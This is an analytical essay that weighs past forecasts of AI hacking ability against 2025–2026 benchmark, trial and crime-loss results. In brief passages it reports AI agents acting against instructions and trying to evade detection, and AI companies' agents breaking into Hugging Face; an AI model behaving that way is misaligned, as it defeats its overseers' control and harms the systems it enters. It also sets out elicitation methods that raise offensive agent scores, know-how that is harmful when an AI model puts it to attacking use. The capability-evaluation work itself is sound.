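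CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports other doubts from security professionals. HackerOne's co-founder, Michiel Prins, said tools like XBOW's excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. The ranking also compared a venture-funded company with individuals, and XBOW was spending more on running the tool than it earned in rewards. People chose the targets and reviewed the reports before submission. Still, companies rated about a third of the flaws submitted over 90 days as high or critical.

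### Why tests of whole attacks moved so late

Irregular designed *CyScenarioBench* to test whether models could combine separate skills into an attack. Its scenarios are based on real incidents and include simulated employees and monitoring tools. The model has to choose between possible routes, keep track of what it has done and recover from its own mistakes.

Irregular found that GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on about 80% of attempts at single tasks, both in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws. It completed no scenarios, and neither did GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

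A simple calculation helps to explain the delay. If an attack requires n steps in a row and a model succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability pⁿ:

| Success at each step | 10-step attack | 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 98% | 82% | 52% |

Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry one that fails, so these numbers aren't estimates for any actual network. But they show how steady improvement on single tasks can leave the number of completed attacks near zero for a long time and then raise it suddenly.

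Irregular's results changed in March 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking completed 5 of the 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 11%, and that in April GPT-5.5 completed 7, with an average of 26%.

Some of the jump from zero to five may have come from better elicitation. Irregular ran GPT-5.4 Thinking with techniques meant to maximise its performance, but had used a different set-up for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's practice networks, solving 11 of 15 scenarios instead of 12. If the newer set-up would have helped GPT-5.3-Codex too, Irregular's test could have given two months' notice.

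Partial progress is a better early indicator than completed attacks. Before any model had finished The Last Ones, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Scoring only complete successes would have given that model the same zero as one that failed at the first step.

Tests of whole attacks also went out of date quickly. The Decoder reported that by May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed both practice networks on which AISI was then reporting results. Irregular has since built a harder test, FrontierCyber, which uses current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of FrontierCyber's 197 challenges. In one of them, the model used a previously unknown flaw in a popular database system. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner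 would take several days to find and exploit that flaw.

### How newer models overtook RAND's trial

RAND's trial, which AISI commissioned, ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues used leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants had eight hours for challenges in attacking networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Most of the gains from AI were not statistically significant, and almost no one completed the harder chains.

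AI may have made a difference even though the result was statistically insignificant. If the researchers divided the 157 participants evenly by two skill levels and by whether they had AI, each group had about 39 people. With completion rates near 50%, a difference below about 22 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The 18-point gain for novices on the easiest chain would fall below that threshold, but a real gain of that size would matter a great deal.

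The chatbots' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three or more times. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, so AI seems to have helped them start more than it helped them finish.

In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, but one model benefited from progress that another had already made on the target.

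RAND published the trial on 28 May, after agents had already solved its challenges, and published the retest on 25 June. The trial measured how much the chatbots of summer 2025 had helped people. Anyone who concluded from it on 28 May that novices still couldn't carry out these attacks with AI would have been wrong.

The trial was sound, but it takes time to recruit people, observe them for months and review the results. The findings were published about nine months after the trial began. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that AI can complete grows almost fourfold in nine months.

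The retest used newer models, and it also replaced the trial's chatbots, which people had to operate, with agents that ran commands and corrected their own mistakes. RAND didn't report a test of the 2025 models as agents, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from removing the person.

A live university contest suggests that AI's results depended partly on the person using it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 contestants who were given an AI assistant, and separately tested autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. Poor prompts and missing context were the main obstacle for people using AI, and the contestants ended with lower expectations of AI than they had started with. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96. A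 trial of people using chatbots can therefore find little uplift even when the same generation of AI would do well alone.

Repeating an old test is much faster than running a new trial. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes a test that the security company Forescout ran in 2025 and repeated in 2026. In 2025, 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, every new model completed both vulnerability research tasks, and half wrote a simple exploit by themselves.

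### When the ability spreads

Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations in April 2026, so its success didn't mean every attacker had the same ability. One way to estimate when they might have it is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI measured this lag by matching open models with closed models of similar hacking ability and counting the months between their releases.

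The leading open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well on single tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a practice network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the lag of open models behind closed ones at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate from practice networks is weaker because AISI has few of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

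If the lag held, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. They would match GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, between January and April 2027. But a lag measured during ordinary progress may not hold after a jump in capability. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The lag is more useful for abilities that AI already had before April. RAND's agents ran on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's single tasks. Within weeks of the trial's publication, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which could probably solve many of RAND's challenges. Its developer could not withdraw it or monitor who was using it. A long attempt on a practice network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

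### Which early signals would have appeared anyway?

An early signal is useful only if it is more likely to appear before a jump in AI's hacking ability than before a stall. Suppose someone in mid-2025 gave a 20% chance that AI would complete an attack on a practice network within a year. If a signal appears 90% of the time before such a jump and 60% of the time without one, seeing it should raise the estimate only to 27%. If it appears just 10% of the time without a jump, the estimate should rise to 69%.

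At least one early indicator, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, was a false alarm. Machines found, exploited and repaired flaws by themselves, but almost ten years passed before AI completed The Last Ones. Jamf's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* describes the 2016 systems as deeply capable, but only within a narrow, carefully defined environment. The AI Cyber Challenge semifinal in 2024 could reasonably have looked like a repeat, since purpose-built systems were again searching for planted flaws. The final was better evidence, because the share of flaws found had more than doubled in a year, on software that people use.

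XBOW might well have reached its ranking even if AI's hacking ability had not jumped later. Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW's find flaws that are easy to test for and confirm automatically. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* attributes XBOW's success to conventional software that checks the AI's findings. The ranking rewards volume, so a company with a weaker model could also have climbed it with good checking software and thousands of targets.

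The 92% score on beginners' puzzles was a false alarm for a different reason. Petrov and Volkov cite an earlier result of up to 40% for the same model, GPT-4o, and attribute the improvement to five weeks of work on elicitation. The higher score gave good reason to distrust low scores elsewhere, but it wasn't evidence that models themselves were improving.

General coding ability would probably have risen regardless of progress in hacking, because companies had strong commercial reasons to improve it. At the end of 2025, AI completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. That success rate was compatible with either rapid progress in hacking or a long struggle to combine separate skills into an attack.

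The live contests and the AI Cyber Challenge final were probably the best early signals, because they used new tasks and gave 8 to 13 months' notice. They aren't fully independent evidence, though, because progress at a few companies could have improved several indicators at once. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the Challenge's finalists credits to use their models, and Claude powered one of the best agents in the March contest.

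## Which forecasts expected too much, too soon?

Most forecasts about AI's hacking capability were too cautious, but some forecasts about its use and harm were far too early. Contrary to forecasts, self-directing malware did not take over in 2018, deepfake scams probably did not cost $250 million in 2020, and no AI attack had led the UN Security Council to hold an emergency session by autumn 2026. Several of these predictions came from companies that sold protection against the attacks they predicted.

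### Self-directing malware

In November 2017 the security company Fortinet predicted that criminals would replace botnets with "hivenets". A botnet is a group of hijacked devices that a criminal controls remotely. In a hivenet, the devices would share what they learned, find vulnerable targets and act without the criminal's instructions. SC Media's *Attack of the cyber-bees* reports that Fortinet's strategist, Derek Manky, expected the change by the end of 2018.

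There is no public sign that hijacked devices were organising themselves by the forecast date or have done so since. The closest match is a set of attacks that the NCSC described in November 2026, in which attackers used AI agents to run hacking tools, but the hijacked devices were not organising themselves.

Before hivenets had appeared, an article in IT-Online presented Fortinet's data from the end of 2017 as reinforcing many of its predictions, because attackers were targeting several weaknesses and devices at once. Such attacks fall well short of hivenets, whose devices would choose their own targets. The article also quotes a Fortinet blog post predicting that criminals would "eventually" replace botnets, without giving a date. A year later, according to Techzine, Fortinet's experts thought hivenets were only a matter of time.

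Fortinet also predicted that machines would create malware entirely by themselves, using automatic vulnerability detection, "if not next year, soon". Claude Mythos Preview showed roughly that ability in April 2026, more than eight years later. Fortinet, which sells a product called Security Fabric, recommended "fabric-based" security in the same press release as these predictions.

A few months before Fortinet's forecast, the security company Cylance polled people at the Black Hat security conference. According to Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017), 62% believed attackers would use AI in the coming year. The poll had only 100 respondents (SC Media, *Hackers will weaponize AI, survey says*), and Cylance sold AI-based protection (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infosec Pros*). The forecast is also too vague to grade, since one criminal using a machine-learning tool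 would have made it correct.

### Deepfake losses and ChatGPT attacks

In October 2019 the research firm Forrester predicted that deepfake scams, which use convincing fake audio or video, would cost more than $250 million in 2020. Forrester's *Predictions 2020* cites one case, in which fraudsters took $243,000 from a German energy company. Reaching $250 million would have taken more than a thousand frauds of that size.

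Forrester's forecast of $250 million in deepfake losses for 2020 was probably much too high, though I know of no reliable count. Victims reported $4.2 billion in losses from all online crime to the FBI that year, so $250 million would have been 6% of the total. In 2025, when deepfakes were better and easier to make, complaints that mentioned AI in any way accounted for only 4.3% of reported losses. The comparison is rough because many victims never report to the FBI, and Forrester did not limit its forecast to those who do.

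Forrester sells research and advice to businesses, so it benefits when executives worry about new threats. After making the prediction, it advised investing in staff training. Nextgov's *2020 is the Year Data Gets Weaponized* (2019) reports that Forrester also expected "evil" to adopt AI faster than security leaders could.

BlackBerry's *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* (2023) reports a January 2023 survey of 1,500 IT decision-makers, taken soon after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 51% expected a successful cyberattack credited to ChatGPT within a year, and 78% expected one within two years. The median respondent therefore expected one by about January 2024.

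Whether the respondents to BlackBerry's survey were right depends on how serious the attack had to be. Metaculus had a question about a major attack using a language model, and Manifold's copy of it required a death, at least $10 million in damage, or the shutdown of basic functions at a large company or a medical or government facility. That copy resolved no for the period before 2025. But a single successful phishing email written with ChatGPT could have satisfied BlackBerry's wording. BlackBerry also sold AI-based security and used the survey to argue that companies needed it.

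In August 2024, the analyst firm Gartner (2024) predicted that generative AI would be involved in 17% of all cyberattacks and data leaks by 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Gartner made the prediction while forecasting that companies would spend 15% more on security in 2025, and it sells advice on such spending. In the FBI's figures for 2025, only 1.5% of data-breach complaints and 0.4% of ransomware complaints mentioned AI. But victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so Gartner could be right even if no official statistic confirms it.

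### Blackouts and emergency debates

Warnings about AI-caused blackouts are harder to grade than forecasts about malware, because they often have no deadline. In Axios' *The Big One* (February 2026), seven former officials and security experts were still describing major AI-enabled attacks as future possibilities. Former US defence secretary Leon Panetta worried that attackers would cut the power and disable backup systems. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, suggested that a state could cause an outage by accident if it lost control of an AI agent inside a water or food system.

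Forecasters who had to give a probability were much less alarmed. Those on Metaculus ended up putting the chance of a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster before 2025 at 1% or less.

In October 2025, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted more boldly that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger "the first NATO/UN emergency debate on AI security" within a year. State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* explains that the prediction would count as correct if a specific attack led to an urgent session of the UN Security Council or to the kind of consultations NATO members hold when one of them feels threatened. A scheduled debate would not count.

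On 23 September 2026 the Security Council did hold a high-level meeting on AI. Yoshua Bengio warned the meeting that AI agents had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Hugging Face also spoke, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. But there is no evidence that an attack triggered the meeting. It took place during the General Assembly's annual gathering, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

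State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades the prediction "Partial", but by the publishers' own standard it should be a miss. The Security Council had already held a scheduled debate on AI in September 2025, before the publishers made the prediction, so a second scheduled debate was not progress towards an emergency session.

The publishers gave no probability, and State of AI Report says most of its predictions are about unusual events, so the miss doesn't show that they thought an emergency debate was likely. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and it attributes the misses more to wrong timing than to wrong direction.

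The UN Security Council may rarely hold an emergency session over hacking alone. In early 2026 it held one about a US military operation in Venezuela, in which cyber operations reportedly played a supporting role, according to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Anthropic's disclosure of an espionage campaign run mostly by Claude led only to letters from members of Congress and briefings for government agencies.

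### What the loss figures show

The best official figures on harm come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives total losses of $20.9 billion for 2025, up 26% in a year, of which $893 million came from complaints that mentioned AI. Very little of that involved breaking into computers:

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
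|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (tricking firms into sending money) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Data breach | $435 million | $4.3 million | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| Malware | $19 million | $1.2 million | 6.4% |
| All online crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI's "cyber threats" category covers data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets and SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. In complaints that mentioned AI, losses from these crimes came to about $6.3 million, or 0.7% of all AI-related losses. Forrester's deepfake forecast was therefore closer to the kind of harm that followed than Fortinet's forecast of hivenets.

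These figures could be too low or too high. The FBI notes that many victims of investment scams don't realise AI was involved. Its ransomware figure usually leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount. But the full loss counts as AI-related even if the scam would have worked without AI. The FBI did not record AI involvement in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine.

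A steep rise in losses from online crime is poor evidence that an AI forecast came true, because losses were already rising very quickly without generative AI. Total losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released, and by 21% to 33% a year from 2023 to 2025. The dollar increases were largest in 2024 and 2025, however.

Whether a forecast looks too high can also depend on the statistic used to check it. *Top Four Security Predictions for 2020* (Lonas, 2020) cites a Juniper Research forecast that data breaches would cost more than $5 trillion in 2024. That year, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses from all online crime to the FBI, about 1/300 of the forecast. Estimates of total cost and reports from victims measure different things, so anyone forecasting losses has to specify the source of the figures.

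Reports from companies that investigate break-ins give more detail about methods, but little about how much AI contributed. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) cites Verizon's 2025 finding that exploitation of vulnerabilities had risen by 34%. Stolen login details and software flaws were still the leading ways in. The paper also cites CrowdStrike's finding that 81% of intrusions carried out by a person at a keyboard involved no malware. An attacker with a stolen password may have used AI to get it or may have bought it, and the victim's records will often look the same.

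### Why capability did not bring more harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the research organisation SaferAI, helps to explain why capability is a poor guide to harm. In it, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate harm from four quantities:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

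Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI doubles their chance of success, the expected harm rises to $100 million, but if better defences then halve that chance, the harm returns to $50 million. Tests of hacking ability mainly help to estimate the chance of success. When nine security experts made estimates for one of the models, they disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities.

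Attackers also had cheap methods that already worked. Koch cites OpenAI's finding that malicious users mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods. Investment scammers took more than $8 billion from victims in 2025 without needing to find software flaws, so they had little reason to build a hivenet.

Criminals also take time to adopt new methods because most buy tools and services from others, so an ability has to become a product before it spreads. Koch expects criminal services that package AI agents for multi-step attacks to appear 18 to 36 months after spring 2026.

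Very large attacks need much more than hacking skill. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the research organisation GovAI, considers an attack causing $100 billion in damage. That would mean blacking out about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove. The main limit seems to be the attackers' capacity to run such a large operation.

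Defenders have the same tools, and some got Mythos Preview first. The record number of software fixes in 2026 may have prevented attacks, but nobody can directly count the attacks they prevented.

It is hard to tell whether attackers used AI, so estimates of the harm from AI-powered attacks miss some of it, but they can also be too high. A RAND Forecasting Initiative question cites a survey in which half of respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had already faced an AI-powered attack. In 2025, the FBI received only 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI. Neither figure is a reliable measure of how often attackers use AI. But poor attribution can't explain why there have been no huge AI-caused blackouts, because people would notice a blackout whatever its cause.

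### Is the harm only delayed?

The harm may simply be late. The FBI's latest figures end in December 2025, four months before Mythos Preview. The FBI published its 2025 report in April 2026, so figures for 2026 will probably not appear until spring 2027. Low losses in 2025 are therefore weak evidence about the effects of models released since.

Some evidence from 2026 supports a delay. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that began in September, when open-weight models were catching up with the closed models of the spring. Murray and colleagues modeled nine scenarios and estimated that the AI of 2025 already increased risk in seven of them. They estimated that risk would rise significantly further once AI could do every task on a second benchmark and on *Cybench*, as it now can. However, they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

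GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group of experts about worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed the relevant AI capability would be widely available. No such attack was publicly known by 5 December.

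Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the harm may stay limited. By early November, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. The attacks reported later that month used no new flaws. The break-ins by AI companies' own agents that summer also did little known direct damage.

I think delay better explains the missed forecasts about ordinary crime, because criminals have started using AI agents, which are cheap to run. It is a less convincing explanation for the missed forecasts about blackouts, where hacking skill does not seem to be the main obstacle.

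Even if the early forecasts eventually come true, they came too soon to be useful. A company that bought protection against hivenets in 2018 would have spent eight years defending against something that still hasn't appeared, while criminals kept using stolen passwords.

The State of AI Report now predicts that by autumn 2027 an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights of a leading AI company's closed model, which are the numbers needed to run a copy of it. The company might keep such a theft secret, so the prediction could come true and still be counted as wrong.

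## Why did most capability forecasts come in too slow?

Many forecasters underestimated AI's hacking ability because they started from test scores lower than existing models could have achieved. Experiments support this explanation better than any other, but it probably explains only a year or two of the error, and some forecasts were off by much more. Five other explanations are plausible, but each fits only some of the forecasts.

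### Judging the next model by the present one

A list of what today's best model can't do goes out of date much sooner than the few years for which people may rely on it. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year.

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* placed models at about undergraduate level in cybersecurity and below the thresholds for substantially higher national security risk. Later that year, Anthropic noted that models still had trouble sticking to a long plan when they met unexpected obstacles. Both statements reasonably described the models of the time, but 13 months after the March post, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a practice network. Although Anthropic had described the March results as early signs of rapid progress,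 a reader who remembered only the limitations would have badly underestimated how fast models would improve.

This habit could explain why the NCSC expected AI to give attackers little help in moving through a network and skilled attackers to have to stay involved. It doesn't explain the low forecasts for *Cybench*, because the AI Digest respondents and Pimpale and colleagues all expected models to get much better but underestimated how much.

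### Weak elicitation

If testers don't bring out a model's full ability, every forecast based on its score starts too low. This would explain much of the error in Peters's trend line and in the *Cybench* forecasts.

The research group Palisade ran one of the clearest experiments. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 85 puzzles of high-school level and kept improving the set-up around it:

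| Set-up | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, ten actions | 30% |
| Ten attempts, ten actions each | 50% |
| Five attempts, 30 actions each, better tools and prompts | 92% |
| The same, with another model, o1-preview, making the plan | 95% |

The improvements were ordinary. GPT-4o wrote down its reasoning before each action, could see everything it had already tried, and had common hacking programs installed. When the researchers removed features one at a time, the score fell by only 3 to 10 percentage points. Petrov and Volkov give 40% as the earlier result, but that was for an older model, GPT-4, on a version of the task set that included unsolvable tasks, so 30% is the fairer starting point.

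GPT-4o may have seen some of the puzzles in training. When the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those puzzles were probably just easy. But GPT-4o had the same training data in every row of the table, so memorization is a poor explanation for the rise from 30% to 92%.

Other teams found similar gains. According to Petrov and Volkov, Google's Project Zero made simple changes to an agent and raised its scores on two of Meta's tests of memory errors from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%. Good elicitation doesn't have to take long. In the March 2025 contest where four agents solved 19 of 20 tasks, one team had spent about 500 hours building its agent and another 17 hours. A third agent was an off-the-shelf coding tool with a suitable prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have reportedly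 found more hacking ability in some models than testers had measured before release.

Measured capability also depends on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress. The larger budget also made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

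Tests with a small token budget miss the most impressive results first, because the number of tokens a task requires is roughly proportional to the time a person needs for it. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, its 32-step practice network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Hacking seems to benefit more from a larger token budget than some other skills do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On two software benchmarks, going beyond the usual budget added only 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. This fits the AI Digest survey, in which respondents underestimated scores on *Cybench* and overestimated those on SWE-bench Verified. FrontierMath fits less well, because a larger budget added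 nearly 12 points there but the median forecast was almost exactly right.

Limited budgets can't explain much of the error in older forecasts. AISI reports that spending more rarely changed the results for models from before November 2025, because they soon got stuck. Palisade's experiment showed that better tools and prompts did help older models. But poor tools and prompts are a poor explanation for the error in AI researchers' 2023 forecast about patching a security flaw, because the researchers were asked what a rich laboratory could achieve with a year of effort, not what existing models had scored on a test.

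### Waiting for special training data

Forecasters who thought AI had to learn hacking from a rare collection of exploits expected slow progress until someone assembled one. The NCSC reasoned this way about advanced malware in January 2024.

Models turned out to gain much of their hacking ability from general skills. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity as a direct result of its ability to understand and modify complex software. According to a news report quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the model had no specific training for cybersecurity. In June 2025, Anthropic had already reported that models without such training could succeed in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines if they had the right toolkit.

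These results show that an attacker didn't need to collect security data, but such data may still have mattered. Outsiders can't check what went into the training data, and even a model with no special training has presumably read a lot of public writing about software flaws.

A shortage of data may still be limiting AI's stealth, where GPT-6 Astra hardly improved on the previous model. Lohn warned in 2025 that AI would have less data on rare or new tactics, and attackers who go unnoticed seldom publish their methods. The data explanation also has little to do with forecasts based on benchmark scores, because those forecasts extend a trend regardless of where the ability came from.

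### Treating an attack as a row of separate obstacles

CSET's 2020 report and the NCSC's 2024 assessment both considered an attack stage by stage. This helps defenders: *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the stages to compare how much harder different defences would make an attack. But considering the stages separately can make a complete attack seem far off. If AI is weak at four stages, an analyst may expect it to need four separate advances, even though one general improvement, such as getting better at noticing and fixing mistakes, could help with all of them.

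The arithmetic of long chains is also easy to misjudge. The formula pⁿ, for n steps that each succeed with probability p, assumes that one failure ends the attempt. If the model recovers from a share r of its errors, the probability becomes (p + r(1 − p))ⁿ. For a 32-step attack:

| Success at each step | No recovery | Recovers from half its errors | Recovers from nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
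| 80% | 0.1% | 3% | 52% |
| 90% | 3% | 19% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 85% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 97% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing the attack from 3% to 72%, though the gain looks modest on a test of single steps. A model that still gets only 90% of steps right on the first try benefits as much if it learns to fix nine in ten of its errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect by the number of steps in a row that a model has a 50% chance of completing, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is its success rate on each step. That is about 7 steps at 90% and 69 at 99%.

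Real models don't have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the information they needed to keep a running total of numbers. Once a model had made mistakes, it became more likely to make others, and larger models had the same problem unless they reasoned before answering. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments on two open models and found that they did worse on the same opening steps when the task was twice as long. Both findings suggest that the table overestimates how well models do on long tasks.

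The evidence on time horizons also conflicts with a constant error rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) shows that if the risk of failure were the same for every minute of human working time, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured ratios between a sixth and a quarter. The difference doesn't prove that risk changes during a task, though, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

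The table may be too pessimistic in other respects. A model may find a shorter route, and the National Academies expect AI to compress attackers' work into fewer steps. If a model completes each step 95% of the time and can't recover from a failure, halving the attack from 32 steps to 16 raises its chance of success from 19% to 44%.

We can roughly check this against AISI's results on The Last Ones. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps, would have 97.6% reliability per step and a 46% chance of finishing. It finished 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would have a 22% chance, but it finished none of its 10. Both models finished less often than this predicts, as we would expect if a few steps were much harder than the rest, although ten attempts each are too few to be sure. The stage-by-stage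 analysts may therefore have been right that particular obstacles mattered but overestimated how long they would last.

This explanation doesn't fit the *Cybench* forecasts at all. Those tasks mostly test one skill at a time, and forecasters underestimated AI there too.

### Assuming no breakthrough

Reasoning models began to appear in late 2024, months after the NCSC had assumed there would be no significant breakthrough. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted nearly all their curves to older kinds of model.

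Models did much better on long tasks when they reasoned before answering. In the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer immediately. R1, the version that reasons first, could do more than 100 steps, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Lyptus's two doubling times, 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, show roughly how much this could affect a forecast. A forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do in October 2024 but used the slower rate would have predicted May 2027 for an ability that arrived 13 months earlier, in April 2026.

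However, the AI Digest survey opened after o1-preview was available, and some respondents answered after OpenAI had announced the stronger o3. The NCSC's May 2025 forecast came later still. The Finnish specialists writing in December 2022 had never seen a reasoning model, yet they correctly expected AI to find vulnerabilities on its own within five years.

### Cautious official wording

A public body that raises a false alarm loses credibility, while saying "no evidence so far" is nearly always defensible. This could explain the careful wording of the NCSC's assessments and the *International AI Safety Report*. The explanation is hard to test because we would have to know what the officials privately believed.

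Caution of this kind can't be the main cause of the errors, because Peters and the AI Digest respondents spoke only for themselves and their forecasts were still too low. Some institutions were also willing to be bold. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic recalled that the company had described an "inflection point" for AI in cybersecurity the previous autumn and had warned that progress could become quite fast. The warning showed good judgement, although it gave no date and Anthropic had different incentives from a government agency.

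### Why hacking may suit AI training

Modern AI training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This works best when checking is fast and reliable and takes little compute.

Hacking often meets those conditions. No expert has to grade an attempt, because a computer can check whether a submitted flag is correct or an exploit gave control of the machine. Lohn pointed out in 2025 that developers can also generate new data by running experiments or by having AI attackers and defenders play against each other, as chess programs do.

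Feedback helps models during a task as well as in training. AISI found that extra computing power seems to help most where a model can check its own work. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with weaker feedback, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Kwa and colleagues likewise saw models struggle in messy environments without clear feedback. Lack of feedback may be another reason AI is weak at stealth, since an intruder often can't tell whether anyone has noticed.

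This argument is in tension with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. If the model had no specific training in hacking, it can't have learned mainly from feedback on hacking tasks. It could still have learned from ordinary programming, where automatic tests show whether code works, and applied that skill to hacking.

Feedback also explains AI's improvement better than it explains why people didn't expect it. Computers can check answers to SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath too, yet the AI Digest respondents didn't underestimate progress on either.

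### Can such a small record support a diagnosis?

Only about ten forecasts of hacking ability were precise enough to compare with what happened, and their errors are closely related. Ten independent forecasts, each equally likely to be too slow or too fast, would all be too slow about one time in a thousand. If a single surprise determined all ten errors, they would all be too slow half the time.

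Most of the forecasts missed the faster progress that began with reasoning models, and several also missed the jump in April 2026. Ordinary programming ability was improving at a similar pace, so the errors may have more to do with AI progress in general than with hacking. Because the forecasts missed the same events, their errors are correlated, and they count as fewer independent forecasts. If the errors of n forecasts have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess, that is 1.4.

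The April jump was too small to explain the worst errors. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were wrong by seven or eight years.

Part of the apparent bias comes from judging forecasts before their deadlines. Suppose half of all forecasts for 2033 are too slow and half too fast. By December 2026, events can have refuted only the slow ones, because the fast ones can't be proved wrong until 2033. The researchers' forecast about patching a flaw is in the record partly because it was too slow. The *Cybench* forecasts don't have this problem because their deadline has passed.

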